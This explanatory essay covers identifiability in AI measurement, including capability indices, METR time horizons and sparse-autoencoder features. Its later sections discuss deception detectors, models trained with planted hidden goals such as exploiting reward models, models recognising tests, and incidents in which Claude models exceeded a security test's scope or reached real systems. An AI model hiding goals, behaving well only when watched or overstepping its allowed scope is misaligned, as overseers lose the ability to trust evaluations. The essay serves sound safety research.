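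$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \text{ only when } \theta = \theta'$$

A shopper who knows only that a pen and a notebook together cost £5 can't work out the price of the pen, even with a thousand more receipts for one pen and one notebook. More data of the same kind reduce random error, but they don't make a quantity identifiable. The shopper could work out the price with a receipt for two pens and a notebook, or with an extra assumption, such as that the two items cost the same.

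Some of these ambiguities are harmless, such as the arbitrary zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ambiguity matters more if the scores don't determine whether two steps in capability are equally large, or if activations don't determine which features a language model has.

### Order, gaps and multiples

People who say that AI progress is slowing down or speeding up are comparing the sizes of steps, which is valid only on some types of scale.

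| Scale | What the numbers give | What can change without losing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any values that keep the same order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and the relative sizes of gaps | The zero and the unit | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and multiples | The unit | Kelvins, metres |

The increase from 20°C to 30°C is half the increase from 100°C to 120°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius scale's zero point is a convention.

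Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that measures of AI capability are reliable only as ordinal scales. A benchmark score is a ratio scale for correct answers, since six is 50% more than four, but someone who gets six questions right isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

The objection is older than language models. Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, holds that psychometricians build their statistical models on the assumption that traits such as intelligence come in equal units. Traditional IQ tests are a clear example. The test-maker ranks people by total score, then assigns IQs so that the ranks form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the test-maker assigned the numbers that way.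 A different curve would keep everyone in the same order but change the gaps between their scores.

### One set of scores, three histories

IRT looks less arbitrary, because it estimates capability from the scores instead of imposing a bell curve. But its *link function*, the curve that turns the gap between capability $C$ and difficulty $D$ into an expected score, does much the same work. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. Under the usual logistic link, the models are one unit apart. Another standard choice is the *complementary log-log* link:

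$$\text{score} = 1 - e^{-e^{\,C-D}}, \qquad C - D = \ln(-\ln(1 - \text{score}))$$

This puts the three models at −0.37, 0.27 and 0.75, so the steps are 0.64 and 0.48. The mirror image of this curve, the *log-log* link, makes the second step larger.

| Link function | First step | Second step | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | Slowing down |
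| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | Speeding up |

All three links reproduce the scores exactly, and each of the unfamiliar ones has a sensible rationale. The complementary log-log link is correct if a model succeeds whenever it has at least one workable idea and the number of such ideas follows a Poisson distribution with mean $e^{C-D}$. The log-log link is correct if the model fails whenever it makes at least one mistake and the number of mistakes follows a Poisson distribution with mean $e^{-(C-D)}$.

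With many benchmarks, researchers can sometimes use the data to choose between link functions. Chess organisations switched from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark data have so far been much less useful for this choice, since the Epoch index predicts scores about as well with a straight line as with the logistic curve.

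The index also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this, because it means that on every benchmark with the same discrimination, going from 22% to 37% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. *Mokken scaling*, an alternative from psychometrics, assumes only that higher capability never lowers the expected score, so capability no longer has units. A researcher can replace every $C$ with $e^C$, or any other increasing function of $C$, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match without changing any prediction, so the data identify only the order of the capabilities.

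The *Rasch model*, by contrast, assumes that all questions have the same discrimination. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, on every question. That is a real unit, but it measures the odds of answering questions like these correctly, which may not rise in proportion to mathematical ability. The unit is also unavailable for most AI benchmarks, because their questions differ in discrimination.

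Michell adds that more precise questions can leave a scale without units. Suppose every question has a sharp threshold, so that models below it always fail and models above it always pass. A model that passes the ten easiest questions is better than one that passes only the nine easiest, but nothing shows how far apart the thresholds are. It seems odd that a true scale of ability would depend on imprecise questions. Lewis replies that a smooth curve may carry more information than a threshold, provided the randomness in the answers reflects how ability works rather than just noise.

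### Capability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures models in a unit from outside the benchmark, human working time. It defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and had to use an expert's estimate instead.

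Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits

$$\text{chance of success} = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. This means that the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. If a model has a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, its odds on a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, or 80%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 7.5 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons.

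The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI system can work unattended. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project about two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most real work is messier.

A 50% success rate could mean an even chance on every task, or consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers can't distinguish this pattern from an even chance on every task using the fitted curve alone, but they can with repeated runs. When Nguyen and Fithian grouped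 runs by AI system and task, they found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. The standard fit predicts about 60% if runs are independent.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's runs to study how the risk of failure changes as an agent works through a task. Even with repeated runs, its results depend on assuming that hidden difficulty has the same distribution in short and long tasks.

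#### The range of the measure

The estimates have risen quickly, from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. No task in the suite used for these estimates took people more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time. Models did worse when the update tested their judgement by having them design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful,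 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Near the top of the earlier suite, the answer depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
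| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower |
| Treating tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | About 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |

All of these, except perhaps the largest correction for errors, fall within METR's usual margin for the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

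METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This change *lowered* its horizon from twelve hours to nine. The failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A measure of capability should not fall when a model does better, so the logistic curve can't be quite right for these data.

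#### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

Even if human time is a ratio scale, equal multiples of it may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve $f$ that all 26 systems share:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$. The fitted curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Versions of the model with the flexible curve predicted held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

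The near-flat stretch doesn't depend on the logistic link. If AI systems succeed about equally often on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, any increasing link will give those tasks about the same difficulty. But a different link would bend the nearly straight line elsewhere.

### The same progress on two axes

AI progress since 2023 looks like a fairly straight line on a graph of the Epoch index, but curves upwards on a graph of time horizons in hours. Lewis argues that the two graphs show nearly the same trend on different axes.

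METR's formula is an item response theory (IRT) model in which the log of a model's time horizon, $\ln h$, is its ability and the log of a task's length, $\ln t$, is its difficulty. Because METR gives every model essentially the same tasks, the share of tasks that a model completes almost determines its $\ln h$. Lewis finds that each additional six percentage points of tasks completed roughly doubles the horizon. Researchers can therefore describe an improvement from 40% to 70% as either a rise of 30 percentage points or a roughly 32-fold increase in the horizon.

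Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. If hours were equal units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks nobody would accept this as a description of capability. The same result follows for any quantity that more than doubles.

Lewis also suggests that the exponential growth in models' horizons comes from how long people take on tasks rather than from AI. In psychometric models, the time a person takes grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. METR's own engineers did some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as outside contractors, but that doesn't make them ten times as capable. If so, a steady gain in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

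The horizon still supports meaningful statements about tasks, such as "It can do tasks that take people twice as long," and an employer who pays by the hour may care about exactly that. The argument applies only to the further inference from task length to capability. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their own model instead of horizons, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's graph on its logarithmic axis, which supports the idea that the two measures give much the same picture.

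### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Its researchers tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each to the earlier data, predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

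On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The conclusion held for four ways of choosing which releases to include. However, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the first three measures well.

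Epoch AI published this in April 2026, four months before Lewis's post, so it isn't a reply. Lewis accepts that the numbers began rising faster in 2024 but suspects that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the Epoch index, these have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older benchmarks. If benchmark designers began testing what the new models were best at, the index would rise faster even if general capability did not.

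Something similar could happen within METR's suite. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Suppose a model's success rate on single actions rises from 95% to 98%. Its success rate on a project made up of 20 such actions in a row would then rise from 36% to 67%. In log-odds, that is a gain of 1.28 for the project and 0.95 for the single action. A statistical model that gives both kinds of task the same slope would therefore show faster progress once AI models had mastered the single actions. Lewis points out that the share of tasks completed starts to climb faster at about 25%, which is where no single actions are left to complete.

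Agreement between the two measures is then weak evidence of acceleration, because both might share the same fault. The WeirdML results fit either account. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for the benchmark's unusual restrictions. Lewis suggests that WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination and no join between old and new tests. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

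Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may really discriminate better, and the index allows for that by giving each benchmark its own slope. Refitting the index to older benchmarks alone would be a natural test, but Lewis expected the remaining data to be too sparse and did not try it.

One mathematical point favours Epoch AI. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. It also multiplies the rates of progress just before and just after a corner by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the rate of progress had tripled overnight, it would have tripled on every smooth scale. But the data aren't good enough to show a corner rather than a gradual bend, and the best fit also includes a jump. On Lewis's account, the scale itself may also have a corner where short tasks give way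 to long ones.

The measures establish that reasoning models could do many things that earlier models could not, but how much the pace of progress changed is much less certain. Epoch AI says that it cannot determine an exact growth rate, and that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### What rank order can support

If researchers can identify only the order of models, they can still support many of the claims that people make about AI.

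| Claim | Does rank order support it? |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Yes |
| An open model has caught up with the best closed model of nine months ago | Yes |
| The advance from GPT-3 to GPT-5 was larger than that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yes, because the first includes the second |
| The advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was twice that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | No |
| Capability is growing twice as fast as before | No |
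| Capability is growing exponentially | No |

Ho and colleagues' method suggested the fourth claim, although many people had found GPT-4 the more impressive advance. Ho and colleagues offered sparse data on the older models as one explanation for the mismatch. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the size of the step depends so much on modelling assumptions.

Claims about observable quantities don't need a scale of capability. A researcher can say that a model completes half of METR's two-hour tasks, or that time horizons double every few months, without deciding what a unit of capability is. The same is true of claims about how much computation is needed to match an older model, or how much customers pay.

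A recent finding about the pace of AI research is harder to defend on these terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, much of which had "multiple plausible interpretations". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, including a doubling of Anthropic's pace on the Epoch index. If each index point gained since October 2025 stood for half as much capability as an earlier one, that doubling would not reflect any speed-up in capability. The range of 1.3 to 3 covers this possibility only if METR considered other scales.

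Strict ordinalism probably goes too far. Lewis concedes that people can rank some gaps between levels as well as the levels themselves, since almost anyone would say that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Someone can also reject a scale on which all progress before last year rounds to zero without knowing which scale is right. Such judgments rule out the most extreme scales but don't distinguish steady progress from a moderate acceleration.

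### Same data, different features

In interpretability, the data may fit several different lists of a language model's features equally well. Researchers can test this by training two SAEs on the same activations with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine their starting weights. If one list fits the data best, both SAEs should find it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several models. For the small open model Pythia 160M, they trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because an SAE's features are numbered arbitrarily, they first had to pair the features across the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions.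 They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. Those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the proportion of features found in only one. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

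The overlap also depended on choices about the SAEs rather than the language model. It fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of features were shared, but for smaller ReLU SAEs.

Two SAEs can learn different features without either being wrong. Suppose a model represents four concepts that are equally common and equally strong, and an SAE has room for three. Leaving out any one concept gives the same error, so there are four equally good answers, and two SAEs that leave out different concepts share two of their three features. Real SAEs can also stop at different local optima, solutions that no small change would improve. Paulo and Belrose give these local optima as the mathematical reason for the disagreement.

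Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. Features shared by more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. This is only modest evidence that the unshared features are real, because partly random SAEs also did well on automated interpretation.

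Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The result resembles Regnault's comparison of thermometers, except that two conflicting readings of one temperature can't both be right, whereas two different lists of features can both be correct but incomplete. Agreement wouldn't prove that a list was correct either, since all SAEs might combine the same two concepts. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Another team had matched features between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs used had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match.

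### High scores for random features

Researchers who know the true factors, usually because they made the data, often measure recovery with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). They correlate each learned feature with each true factor across $n$ samples, ignore the signs, and pair features with factors one to one so that the average correlation is as high as possible. That average is the MCC:

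$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\,\text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\,\big|$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_d$ are the true factors, and $\pi$ assigns a different learned feature $\hat z_{\pi(i)}$ to each of them. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the method has identified every factor.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) calculated the MCC for a "null encoder", whose features were random numbers unrelated to the data. The MCC was 0.83 when there were as many features as factors and twice as many samples as features.

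The extreme case of two samples shows why this can happen. Two points always lie on a straight line, so every correlation is 1 or −1, and pure noise gets an MCC of 1. With more samples, a correlation between unrelated quantities is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the pairing picks the best of $m$ learned features for each factor, and the largest of $m$ such correlations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

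For 65,000 random features and 100 samples, this is about 0.47. With 10,000 samples, it falls to about 0.05.

Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping $m/n$ below 0.1. They note that interpretability researchers often exceed this, for example by testing a model with 4,096 activations per layer on a few hundred samples. The ratio seems to be only a rough guide, because at 0.1 their formula gives 0.25 for 5 features but 0.04 for 1,000. The formula also never gives more than about 0.61 when there are twice as many samples as features, so it doesn't fully explain the 0.83. They also recommend running a null encoder with the same $m$ and $n$ as the real one, which is a safer check than the ratio or the formula.

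Other false positives remain regardless of sample size. Suppose each of two learned features is 60% one factor and 40% the other. If the factors are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.83. If they correlate at 0.9, it rises to 0.98, although the features are just as mixed. An encoder that finds only one factor out of ten can also get a perfect score, because the MCC in Joshi and colleagues' tests is averaged only over matched pairs of features and factors.

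A common alternative, $R^2$, is the share of variation in the true factors that a researcher can predict from all the learned features. It stayed near zero for the null encoder in every setting. But it can be as high for mixed features as for clean ones, since a linear combination of several mixed features can predict each factor perfectly. Joshi and colleagues found no metric that passed all their tests, so they recommend reporting more than one. They built their encoders by hand rather than training them, so their results show clearly where a metric fails but not how often it would fail in practice.

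Even the list of true factors can depend on how researchers describe the system. In an electrical circuit, the voltage is the current times the resistance, and the resistance depends on the temperature. Someone could list all four quantities or only the temperature and the current, which determine the other two. A learned feature that tracks voltage would match a factor on the longer list but be redundant if researchers used the shorter one, and they can't tell from the activations which list to use.

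Chance did not inflate Paulo and Belrose's overlap figures, even though they also come from choosing the best match among many. By the same formula, with the number of dimensions in place of $n$, the best of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16 with a given feature, far below the threshold of 0.7.

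## Properties for which no true label is available

Joshi and colleagues could show that the MCC rewards noise because they had made the true factors themselves. Researchers who want to know whether a language model deceives people, or pursues a goal that it hides from its developers, have no true labels to check against. They can build a detector, often a *probe*, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and labels its answers honest or deceptive. To test the detector, they need to know already which answers are honest and which are deceptive.

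In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has the necessary examples of *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Flattery also misleads users, but a developer can measure it from a model's answers alone and train the model to flatter less. A model that deceives strategically might recognise that it is being measured and behave well until the measurement is over.

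### One answer, several explanations

Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between strategic deception and other kinds from research on animals. A stick insect's body fools predators, and the insect can't stop it. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but by instinct. Of the three, only a poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe and playing differently against someone who wouldn't fall for it.

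Many cases are hard to label. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it whines just as much when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, habit is the likelier explanation. The right label therefore depends partly on what the dog would have done in other circumstances, which a recording of its behaviour can't show.

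It can be hard to tell whether a language model is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers once trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. It was probably producing a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that was trained to summarise loan applications and rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think further investigation is needed to tell.

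Role-play makes labels uncertain in another way. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own stiff posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story, and writing a character who lies does not deceive the reader.

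Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing and much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until somebody asks.

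A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that the model is being honest when it says something false. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. After MASK prompts, by contrast, one sentence telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Gemini wasn't simply obeying the prompt. If a detector doesn't flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen, it may be working correctly, but a researcher who had labelled the claim a lie would count a miss.

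An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so observers who know two of them can often work out the third. With animals, observers can usually guess the desires, such as food or safety, and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. With language models, they are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations fit the same action, so neither is identifiable from the action alone. In a plain conversation, a model's only actions are statements, so observers may have only its other statements to check them against. Agents that use tools offer better evidence, because observers can compare what an agent says with what it does.

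Smith and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the labelling problem. One is to look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead. Such statements are easier to elicit, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.

Researchers can also label deception using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a detector that does well on such cases may only recognise text about deceiving. If researchers label every other transcript honest, they will count it as an error when a better detector catches deception that the model never put into words. Training can also teach models to leave such statements out of their reasoning.

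### Models with a planted goal

Researchers' main substitute for a confirmed natural case of a hidden property is a *model organism*, a model they train to have such a property. Because they chose the property, they know what an auditor should find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a blind test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began exploiting errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data,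 did not.

The result shows that an audit can find a hidden goal, but all four teams examined the same model with the same goal, so we can't estimate from it how often audits would succeed. The training data also contained the invented documents, which were a strong clue for anyone who could search them. If a goal arose by accident, there would probably be no such documents to find.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses many more models, 56 in all, with implanted behaviours that range from subtle to overt and training not to confess them. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set is used to measure how useful those tools are. The agent did best with tools that need only the target model's answers, especially those in which other AI models write varied prompts for the target. Tools that read the target's internals sometimes helped. Some tools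 that had done well when tested alone did not help the agent, so a detector's good score by itself may be weak evidence that it will help in an audit.

Success also depended heavily on how the designers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made audits harder. An overall success rate therefore depends partly on the mix of models in the test set. Suppose an agent finds 90% of the behaviours planted with documents and 30% of those planted with demonstrations. It would score 60% on a set with equal numbers of each, and 75% on a set with three times as many planted with documents. Neither figure measures the success rate for goals that arise in ordinary training, where nobody plants them deliberately.

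#### From planted to natural cases

Smith and colleagues began their project hoping that model organisms would solve the labelling problem, but came to think that they mostly replace it with the problem of checking what the training did. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie more often may only give it a reflex, as with the model that answered Alice wrongly. Training on documents about a fictional world is meant to give a model beliefs instead. Slocum and colleagues, whom Smith and colleagues cite, found that this works only sometimes, and less often when the belief is implausible. To find out whether it worked, a researcher has to use the same methods as for any other model.

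A model trained to lie is too easy a test if it confesses as soon as someone asks whether it lied, so researchers also train it not to confess. If this training works, they can no longer confirm that the model holds a belief by asking about it. One solution is to train the model to hold a belief that affects its behavior in other ways. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a particular gender, which changes the models' answers even though they avoid revealing the belief.

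Planted cases could be easier to detect than natural ones because researchers usually add a single distinct property to a finished model. They could also be harder to detect if the researchers trained the model to hide the property more thoroughly than it would have learned to by accident. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger without natural cases for comparison.

A probe trained on simple deception can detect strategic deception only if both leave some common trace in the activations. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case with no such trace, a model that is only an enormous table of stored answers. People might reasonably call some of its answers deceptive, but its internals would contain no pattern for a probe to find. Real models are not like this, and a probe trained on simple deception may well work on strategic deception. But researchers can't currently check whether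 it does, and a developer would want to know before delaying a release because a probe flagged deception.

Even a detector's failure on planted cases is hard to interpret. Some model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behavior such as deception, may have learned only an automatic response, and a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag it.

### When a model recognises a test

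Behaviour in a test is evidence about behaviour in real use only if the model would act much the same way in both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists deceptive alignment, in which a model merely appears to share its developers' aims, among the failures that behavioural safety measures don't reliably guard against. Suppose a model with a hidden goal misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If a developer runs 100 tests and the model recognises them all, the developer will see no misbehaviour.

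| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that at least one test catches it |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |
| All | 0% |

If the model recognises 90% of tests, running 1,000 instead of 100 brings the chance back to about 99%. If it recognises all of them, extra tests don't help, because they repeat the same error. In the last row, the developer sees 100 clean results, the same as with a harmless model.

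Thinking that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions might have taken many of the same steps as one that didn't care whether the systems were real.

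A separate incident has led to a similar unresolved disagreement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they were aware they were being evaluated.

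Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it will not show which is correct. Their predictions differ if researchers change only how obvious the test is. Smith and colleagues mention such measurements as a practical alternative because they require no judgement about what a model believes or intends. However, researchers can vary only the clues they know about.

### What a clean result is worth

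Let $p$ be the probability, before any test, that a model has a hidden goal. Let $c$ be the detector's *catch rate*, the share of such models that it flags, and let $f$ be its false positive rate, the share of harmless models that it flags. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $p$ = 10% and $f$ = 5%, then out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 don't, and the detector correctly clears 855 of the 900. If it catches 90% of the models with a hidden goal, it misses 10, so 10 of the 865 cleared models (1.2%) have one. If it catches only 20%, it misses 80, so 80 of the 935 cleared models (8.6%) have one.

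| Catch rate | Probability after no alarm | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the detector flags both kinds of model equally often, so neither result changes the probability. With a catch rate of 20%, an alarm triples the probability, while a clean result hardly lowers it. A weak detector can therefore still be worth running for its alarms.

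The catch rate is the quantity that researchers can't measure without confirmed cases. The false positive rate is easier, at least if hidden goals are rare. Suppose 1% of models have one and a detector flags 5% of all models. Then

$$0.01c + 0.99f = 0.05$$

so $f$ must lie between about 4.0% and 5.1%, whereas $c$ could be anything from 0 to 100%. Running the detector on more unlabelled models would make the 5% more precise and leave the catch rate as uncertain as before.

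Using several detectors helps only if they miss different cases. Suppose each of five detectors catches 20% of cases and has a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, five clean results lower the probability that a model has the property from 10% to 4.5%. If the detectors always agree, perhaps because their designers used the same planted models to develop them, five clean results lower it only to 8.6%, the same as one clean result would.

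When misbehaviour leaves traces in the outside world, a missed case can at least be discovered later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three security incidents. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

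Finding all four again is only weak evidence about the catch rate. A scan that caught 70% of such incidents would find all four about 24% of the time, and one that caught half would do so about 6% of the time. The four are also not a random sample, since Anthropic knew about them only because earlier searches had found them. And investigators can confirm these incidents because each involved access to a real system, but they have no comparable way to confirm a hidden goal that a model has not yet acted on.

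### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. This claim serves much the same purpose as the catch rate in the formula. Finding no signs of severe misalignment would be strong evidence that there was none if a model could not plan or act against its developers without leaving signs, and weak evidence otherwise.

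Part of Anthropic's evidence comes from models that it deliberately trained to be misaligned, whose misbehaviour was easy to notice. This evidence supports the claim only if natural misalignment would be about as easy to notice. Anthropic lists, among other limitations, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

METR examined this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic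 left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

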